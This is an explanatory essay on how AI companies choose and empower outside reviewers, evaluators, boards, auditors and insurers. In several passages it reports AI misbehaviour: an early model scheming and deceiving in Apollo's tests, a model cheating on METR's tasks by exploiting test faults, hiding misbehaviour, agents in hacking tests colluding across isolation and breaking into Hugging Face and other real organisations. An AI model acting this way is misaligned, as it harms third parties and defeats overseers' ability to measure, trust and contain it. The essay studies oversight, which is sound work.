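Three years later, a majority of the board opposed even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. It had not put the plan for schools through the board's usual review. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

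The board members had identified the danger and told Axon, which went ahead anyway. Their resignations may have helped to stop the project, although many other people were criticising it by then. But they could resign only once, and doing so left Axon without most of its internal critics. Axon listened to the board in 2019 but not in 2022, probably because the second piece of advice conflicted with something its chief executive badly wanted to do. The board's expertise doesn't explain the difference.

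### Outside tests before a release

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Because the model schemed and deceived so often in its tests, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report on the model.

All three steps seem to have worked. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025. However, Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in early versions. It attributed much of the behaviour to a known problem, the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions. Apollo may have confirmed a failure rather than discovered it. Apollo's tests also put the model in extreme situations, and Apollo acknowledged that many of the deceptions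 would probably have failed in practice.

The case is still a useful example of reporting. Without Apollo, the public might never have learned that a specialist considered an early version unfit to release. But Anthropic chose to publish the advice, and readers had to rely largely on its word that the later version was better.

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR had trouble measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

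The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, based partly on long-term trends and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its judgement of OpenAI's model therefore relied to some extent on OpenAI's own numbers.

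METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was meant only to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

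This was a partial failure of detection, because the test could not measure what METR wanted to know. METR reported the failure clearly, though only with OpenAI's approval. METR did not object to the release, so OpenAI did not ignore a warning. People with experience of catching fraud or exam cheating might help evaluators design better tasks, but in this case they would also have needed OpenAI's approval.

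OpenAI's monitoring caught the model misbehaving and trying to hide it, and OpenAI told METR about these incidents. METR took some reassurance from this, as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. That may be true of obvious misbehaviour, but the incidents are weaker evidence about misbehaviour a model hides well. METR accepts that if future models seem to behave better, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

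### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The victim, rather than a reviewer of any kind, was therefore the first to make the failure public.

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

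Outsiders were valuable here because OpenAI had an interest in how the public understood the incident. But OpenAI controlled access to the evidence. The investigators also worried about deterring other companies from inviting outsiders, and adding other disciplines to the team would not have removed that worry.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause began before the outside reports appeared, so their publication can't have caused it, though the investigation may have added to the pressure on the company.

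### When the outside tester is part of the problem

Outside reviewers can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Irregular, an AI security contractor, had run the tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

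A test of this kind needs a barrier between the model and the rest of the world. Hiring an outside specialist did not ensure that the barrier held, and every extra organisation that runs such tests is another place where someone can make a mistake. Using a contractor also makes it less clear who should check the settings, since the developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has done so.

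OpenAI's agents had also reached a real company during a test that month. Anthropic's use of an outside contractor therefore did not protect it from the kind of accident OpenAI had in its own testing. The technical causes may have differed, but neither test was contained as it should have been. Security specialists may share habits of thought about containment wherever they work. An engineer from the nuclear or chemical industry might have asked sooner what would happen if containment failed, although no one has tested whether adding such an engineer would help.

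Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This was a reasonable response to an accident, but it temporarily reduced outside testing of what the models could do. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use a similar accident as an excuse, so evaluators have reason to keep good safety standards of their own.

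### How these cases became public

Cases in which a company quietly took good advice, or quietly ignored it without a visible disaster, are probably missing from this record, which depends on what became public. The council's objections to adult mode became known because people talked to a newspaper. OpenAI described the flattering update after its users had complained, Anthropic decided to publish Apollo's advice, and Axon's advisers went public when they resigned.

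More cases may become public, but the companies will choose many of them. Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's undisclosed incidents is as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Outsiders cannot check this until OpenAI discloses the incidents.

False alarms are even harder to count. OpenAI's testers may often feel that a model is slightly off, and most of those models may turn out to be fine. If a study included only launches that went wrong, a tester who objected to every launch would appear to have good judgment. The council's warning about adult mode also remains untested, because OpenAI never launched the feature. Judging reviewers fairly would require a record of every serious objection, including those that proved mistaken.

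The table lists seven warnings about products or versions of products. One concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, an advanced model that OpenAI decided to hold back in September 2026. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns.

| Warning | Reviewers from outside the company | Reviewers from other professions | First response |
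|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, facial recognition, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Company agreed |
| Axon, armed drones, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Company went ahead |
| OpenAI, flattering update, 2025 | No | No | Company went ahead |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | No | Company trained the model further |
| OpenAI, adult mode, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Company went ahead |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No | No | Company held back the model |
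| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Teens, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Company disputed the findings |

Whenever the reviewers came from other professions, they also came from outside the company. If they noticed more or spoke more bluntly, the reason could be either their training or their independence. The table has no case of doctors or psychologists employed by the company warning against a launch, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

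OpenAI overruled a warning from its in-house testers in 2025 but listened to one from its in-house researchers in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, the two groups had much the same kind of training. The evidence was probably stronger the second time, since the testers in 2025 had little more than a feeling. But by September 2026, OpenAI also faced lawsuits over users' deaths and public anger about the attack on Hugging Face, so ignoring a warning had become much riskier.

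## Designs in which the company still chooses its reviewers

Most of the people who gave these warnings could not make the company act on them. AI companies and their critics have proposed several ways to strengthen reviewers' position while still letting the company choose them, at least at first. All are voluntary, and they differ in who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, who can publish the findings and who has to respond.

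### Ethics boards

An ethics board advises a company on risks and ethical questions, and the company decides how much power to give it. Google's ATEAC and OpenAI's well-being council could only offer advice, but a company could also let an ethics board review every major release or elect some of the company's directors.

An internal board consists of employees, who know the company well and can easily get information, but management can dismiss them or close the board. Members of an external board, which is a separate organisation with a contract, are harder to punish. But they know less about the company, and it can send them information late or bury the important part in a long document.

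A contract may give an external board less power than it appears to. If the company breaks a promise to follow the board's decisions, it will typically have to pay compensation rather than do what the board decided. Rights under company law are easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a special class of shares that entitles it to elect some of the company's directors.

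Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. They call the trust innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how independent the trust would be in a serious dispute.

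Procedural rules can also weaken a board. A board that can meet only when the company invites it may be unable to respond to an emergency, and one that needs a large majority to object will seldom do so. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, an income few professionals would depend on. But the board held only two official meetings a year, which left little time to examine a product.

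Boards of AI companies and similar bodies have had between five and 22 members. A larger board has room for a doctor, a lawyer and a security specialist, but its members may find it harder to agree. On a smaller board, one member's conflict of interest has more effect on the board's decisions.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019, decides whether Facebook and Instagram should remove particular posts. Meta set up a trust, appointed its trustees and funded it several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. This arrangement makes it harder for Meta to punish members for a decision, though Meta could refuse to provide more money later.

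A special committee chose the first members. The board now chooses new members itself, for three-year terms that it can renew twice. Its bylaws require members from different parts of the world.

Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the board, report that it has issued over 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made over 300 recommendations, which Meta can reject. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of these in whole or in part. That is impressive for an adviser, but the count weights trivial and important recommendations equally, and Meta may have adopted mainly those that required little of it. Some critics have accused the board of avoiding controversial decisions.

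Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to set up similar bodies with funding the company can't take back. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without good cause. They would publish the reasons for their decisions, and the company would have to respond in public to both binding decisions and recommendations.

Such a body would be much less dependent on the company than a typical ethics board, but decisions about AI models differ from decisions about posts in two ways. First, restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so developers have more reason to refuse to be bound. Second, board members can read a disputed post, but a failure in an AI model may stay hidden until someone runs the right test. A panel of lawyers, however distinguished and internationally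 diverse, would have to rely on the developer's engineers unless it had its own testers.

### Safety staff whom the chief executive can't dismiss

A company could also protect the safety staff it already has. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined how OpenAI handled safety warnings internally at the time. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case to executives and the board of directors. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The group's membership changed every year, and the company's safety framework did not protect members from removal.

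The board could overrule the chief executive, but it got its information from people he had chosen. If the team found a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo suggests borrowing from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms. The president can remove them only for cause, and the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest on government securities. At an AI company, the board would have to approve appointments to the safety groups, and members would be protected from removal. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

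These changes would mainly make it easier for reviewers to report problems. A nurse who worked for a health chatbot's developer could write a blunt report about a wrong dose without worrying about her next contract. But any shares she held in the company would still give her a reason to want a successful launch, and the executives could still release the chatbot despite her report. Protection from removal would also cover a reviewer who was lazy or too lenient.

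The design depends on the board's ability to enforce it. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days and the company replaced the board. Caputo accepts that internal protections might fail in a similar fight and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. He also concedes that the protections would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products.

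### Rules for hired auditors

Companies already hire private auditors to check their accounts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar profession for AI safety. It recommends several safeguards for auditors' independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or from an auditor to an AI company.
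- Researchers and companies would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Standard terms would stop companies from rewarding the auditor who accepts the narrowest contract, but a company could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The pollution auditors in Gujarat all worked under the same official rules, but the plants could still pick the ones who gave them clean reports.

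A waiting period would make it riskier for an auditor to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. It would also temporarily exclude people who have just left a developer, a serious loss in such a small field, especially when knowledge of the latest models can go out of date within months.

Auditors could go further by entering their conflicts in a public register, refusing to sell other services to companies they audit, barring lead auditors from owning those companies' shares, and limiting how much of their revenue comes from one client. The revenue limit is the most promising of these measures for reducing the fear of losing a client, which disclosure does not remove. Among the FDA's advisers, too, ties to several companies seemed less of a problem than a tie to one.

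The limit would be hard to set low enough. An auditor that could take no more than 10 per cent of its revenue from any client would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. It could also audit other technology companies, but its staff would then have less time to become experts on the most advanced models.

The proposal also includes four levels of assurance, which would make it harder for a company to present a few days of testing as a full audit. The lowest level is roughly the best that evaluators do today, and it relies heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, evaluators could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

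*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that several auditing organisations could work together, because few have all the necessary skills. The audits it proposes would cover risks including addiction to AI and self-harm, for which a consortium would presumably need psychologists or doctors. But if the company pays the consortium's leader, the leader has a reason to choose partners who won't cause trouble. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or hope to, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits, but they also propose rules that would make their own work less convenient.

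### The White House Accord

Several of the largest AI companies promised outside review in general terms in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House released on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response to them.

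The accord leaves out most of what would make that promise meaningful. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Desai's company sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord still lacks these definitions.

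Desai also argues that outside review needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's governance, controls and evidence. She doesn't think either background automatically qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system.

### From a promise to five conditions

Embedded evaluators would have much better access than most outside reviewers have had. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would host them too, with "employee-like access".

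Investigations after the attack on Hugging Face showed that reviewers with the right expertise also need enough access and time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the three outside investigators two days at its offices, and later extended this to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

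On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and areas of expertise. They should also encourage evaluators to publish disagreements with each other and with company staff.
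3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak freely to the company's board. Companies should be able to redact reports only for a limited time, and only for reasons such as security or customers' privacy.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they embarrass the company.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations with employees.

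Only the second condition concerns diversity. It calls for technical expertise in each area of risk, so a company could meet it with several teams of AI researchers who specialise in different dangers. But publishing disagreements would let outsiders see whether a varied group of reviewers had reached different conclusions. Without this, a company could quote the least worried reviewer and ignore the rest.

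The other four conditions are about incentives, information and the freedom to report. None of them lets an evaluator stop a release, and the letter acknowledges that embedded evaluation can't meet every need for oversight. Its signatories include the head of Transluce and staff at other evaluators that stand to gain from better access and safer funding. The conditions would also expose those evaluators to more scrutiny by requiring them to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

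The Forum has also published a set of terms for outside evaluations called AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common way to describe the conditions they worked under, but a company can refuse its terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

### METR inside Anthropic

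The negotiations were difficult. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on risk. The evaluators generally cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors,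 but says it can share details of a model's design if the stakes are high enough.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

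METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals and foundations and on public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It also keeps the embedded team's work separate from its other projects with Anthropic, so researchers on those projects can't see it.

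These terms come close to the Forum's conditions on access and publication, but Anthropic still chose METR. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or tell them to leave. METR also can't compel Anthropic to act, although the threat of an unflattering report may influence it.

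Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. Those with the least access study narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at an intermediate level would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge in public. SecureBio is at the lowest level, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access.

Accenture would probably fail the Forum's condition on independence. Its AI business, Faculty, is working on a partnership to test Anthropic's models, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards. That deal gives Accenture's managers a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if nobody on the testing team thinks about it. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about outside evaluation. AI agents have attacked Hugging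 Face, which might give it a useful perspective, but it too builds AI tools and would need to disclose its interests.

### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
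- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment will examine OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

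The terms improve on OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. Its sample contract treated the results of tests on unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Apollo says OpenAI can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

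Even so, METR has much wider access at Anthropic than Apollo and Transluce have at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Conversations | Company encourages staff to share information | Staff whom the company has authorised | Researchers whom the company has approved |
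| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can turn down requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

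The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation because outsiders cannot test those models themselves, as they eventually can with released ones. The board's safety committee will see the full findings and could act on a warning about such a model, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo can learn from employees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to raise a concern discreetly would therefore risk the company finding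 out.

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what staff have said. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it report information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Without access to the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the story.

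Checking what employees say is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But OpenAI could check the facts without having to approve them. If it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which should make refusing a little more embarrassing for OpenAI.

### Criticism of the pilot and OpenAI's reply

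Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Limits on access can therefore affect what reviewers detect as well as their independence, because even an expert evaluator may not know which system to look at until someone inside the company mentions it.

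Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September promise an overpromise that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has inside knowledge, but he may also have a grievance, because OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. Mother Jones is similarly critical, and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. But their complaints are easy to check against the published terms, which support the complaints about access.

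OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use.

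OpenAI had examples to follow, although no agreed standard binds the industry. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR wider access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR brings much the same expertise to both companies, so its narrower task at OpenAI reflects what OpenAI was willing to allow.

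Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as valuable work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it doesn't define independence or specify how much access evaluators should have.

### Which disciplines the evaluators bring

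Of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo looks for deception, Goodfire studies the inside of a model, METR searches for misbehaviour during training and Transluce checks whether OpenAI's tests work. This variety is useful, but it is all within one technical field. All four are AI research organisations, and their tasks concern how models behave and whether the company can monitor or correct them.

OpenAI has not assigned an organisation that specialises in medicine, law or labour conditions, or asked anyone to study how its managers make decisions about safety. Some of the assessors may know about these subjects, and Transluce also does research on child safety, but OpenAI has assigned them other subjects. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

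It makes sense to begin with a narrow group. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure to control AI agents, and a doctor could have contributed little to a review of it. A wider range of disciplines would matter more if OpenAI used embedded evaluators to judge whether ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

Because each assessor has its own task, the public will also rarely see two of them answer the same question. OpenAI could give METR and Apollo the same training records and let each publish a judgement of how dangerous the model was. If they disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, though two organisations whose staff have similar training might have overlooked the same problem.

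Goodfire's role is closer to technical support than to oversight. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

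At Anthropic, SecureBio brings expertise that METR's embedded team may lack. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but under its current terms it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some caution is sensible because a careless detail could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could remove such details without having the power to block a conclusion by SecureBio that a model is too dangerous.

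## Designs that take the choice of reviewer away from the company

If METR embarrasses Anthropic, Anthropic can decline to invite it back. Other designs would give some of the power to choose reviewers to a common fund, a licensing authority, an insurer or a government. These designs differ in how much of the choice they take away from the company, and most of the American laws and bills take away very little.

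### A common fund that assigns reviewers

One way to stop a company from rewarding lenient reviewers is to have someone else pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The assessors' findings would not affect how much a company pays.

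An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, such as a record of red teaming and good security, and would approve their methods. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

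Koivula and Tlaie don't specify how the fund would match assessors to companies. Assigning them by lottery, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make it hardest for a company to get a friendly assessor. But AI evaluators are less interchangeable than pollution auditors, and a simple lottery might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. The fund could group assessors by speciality and choose randomly within each group. If only one organisation can test properly for biological weapons risks, though, a lottery wouldn't work, and rotation would mean replacing that organisation with a worse one.

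The fund would also depend on the industry as a whole. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a bad report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers might therefore avoid upsetting the industry even if no assessor feared any single company. Legislators could prevent this by making contributions compulsory. They would probably have to make access to unreleased models compulsory too.

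A fund could make it easier to assemble a mixed team. For example, it could hire a children's nurse for a few months and send her to several companies in turn, even if no single company would have hired her itself. But few nurses have a record of red teaming, so the fund would have to require that experience of the team as a whole rather than of each member.

The model for this proposal is TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, over 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This suggests that businesses can pay for serious inspections without a government forcing them to. However, a boiler explosion damages the owner's own factory, while much of the harm from an AI failure may fall on strangers.

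### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which private bodies do much of a regulator's work. The government decides what outcomes developers must achieve and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check that they do. Each IVO devises its own methods, and the IVOs compete for developers' business. The government supervises the IVOs and can withdraw their licences.

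Suppose a government required health chatbots to recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than one in a million conversations. One IVO might simulate millions of conversations, while another might hire nurses to pose as worried parents. The government would need to know only whether the chatbots each IVO certified met the target, so it would not have to decide in advance which method was better.

The AI Frontiers article *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the case for this design before criticising it. The argument is that legislators and officials understand the most advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and the rules they set soon go out of date. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. In the Fortune commentary *AI labs shouldn't be allowed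 to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that steady demand would create a new profession and so move expertise out of AI companies. Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes IVO legislation, and Hadfield is defending her own idea.

Developers would choose and pay their IVOs, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors under the old system. The main objection is that developers would shop for lenient IVOs, so competition could lower standards instead of raising them.

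In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation and finance, and describe the same incentive. They expect an auditor chosen by the audited company to be lenient in the hope of being hired again, whereas one appointed by a public body would have to do good work to be reappointed. They drew these idealised types from earlier research on auditing and did not measure how well each system worked.

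Supporters reply that the government can punish lenient verifiers. Fathom emphasises that under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a verifier could lose its licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. Whether this would be enough to deter leniency depends on how likely the government is to notice it.

As an invented example, suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the contract if it is lenient, but only 60 per cent if it is strict. Leniency then adds $1.75 million a year to its expected revenue. If losing its licence would cost it $20 million, leniency is still more profitable unless the government has at least about a 9 per cent chance of catching it each year. The government may manage that for wrong doses, which soon produce complaints. For a disaster that might happen once in 50 years, it would have to recheck the models itself,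 which requires the technical staff that IVOs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Before an accident, customers and courts may be unable to tell a lenient verifier from a strict one whose clients happen to be careful. If so, they can't do what another reply relies on, which is to refuse to trust certificates from verifiers with a reputation for leniency.

It would be better for the government to assign each developer an IVO from the licensed list. IVOs could still compete by being more accurate, as the Gujarat auditors did when their pay depended on rechecks. This would reduce the price competition that supporters want, but a low price matters little in a safety check.

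Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. A certificate from an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

### Compulsory liability insurance

The alternative in the AI Frontiers article is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for the damage a dangerous model causes, whereas a verifier that certified the model can keep its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to investigate developers before selling them policies, charge risky ones more and insist that they fix problems. Developers might still choose their insurers, but an insurer that ignored risks to win business could lose its own capital.

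Insurance might also bring in other disciplines without a rule requiring diversity. If wrong doses led to expensive lawsuits, the insurer of a health chatbot would want a children's nurse to test it. But the insurer would have little reason to look for harms that rarely lead to a successful claim, such as a user's gradual emotional dependence. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer discounts to companies that undergo outside assessments, but accept that this depends on liability laws that make clear who is responsible for harm.

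Very rare losses weaken an insurer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. A fair annual premium, before expenses, would be $10 million. An insurer that charged $2 million would lose $8 million a year on average, but it would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. If the annual risk were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 99 per cent. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may be happy to sell cheap policies. Insurers with so few claims also can't learn the right price from experience.

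Very large losses create a different problem, because an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond its capital. If an AI system caused $500 billion of damage, an insurer with $10 billion of capital would go bankrupt after paying 2 per cent of the bill. One faulty model could also harm people in many countries at the same time, so an insurer could not rely on most of its customers making no claims that year. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents because they are systemic and global.

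The government could respond by making insurers responsible for only part of the loss. American law on nuclear accidents requires each reactor operator to buy private cover up to a limit. Above that limit, all the operators share the loss, up to a legal cap on their total liability. Under a similar scheme for AI, insurers would still stand to lose money in moderate accidents, and precautions against those might prevent some of the worst ones. But a model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon, without first causing a smaller accident that would have given the insurer a reason to investigate.

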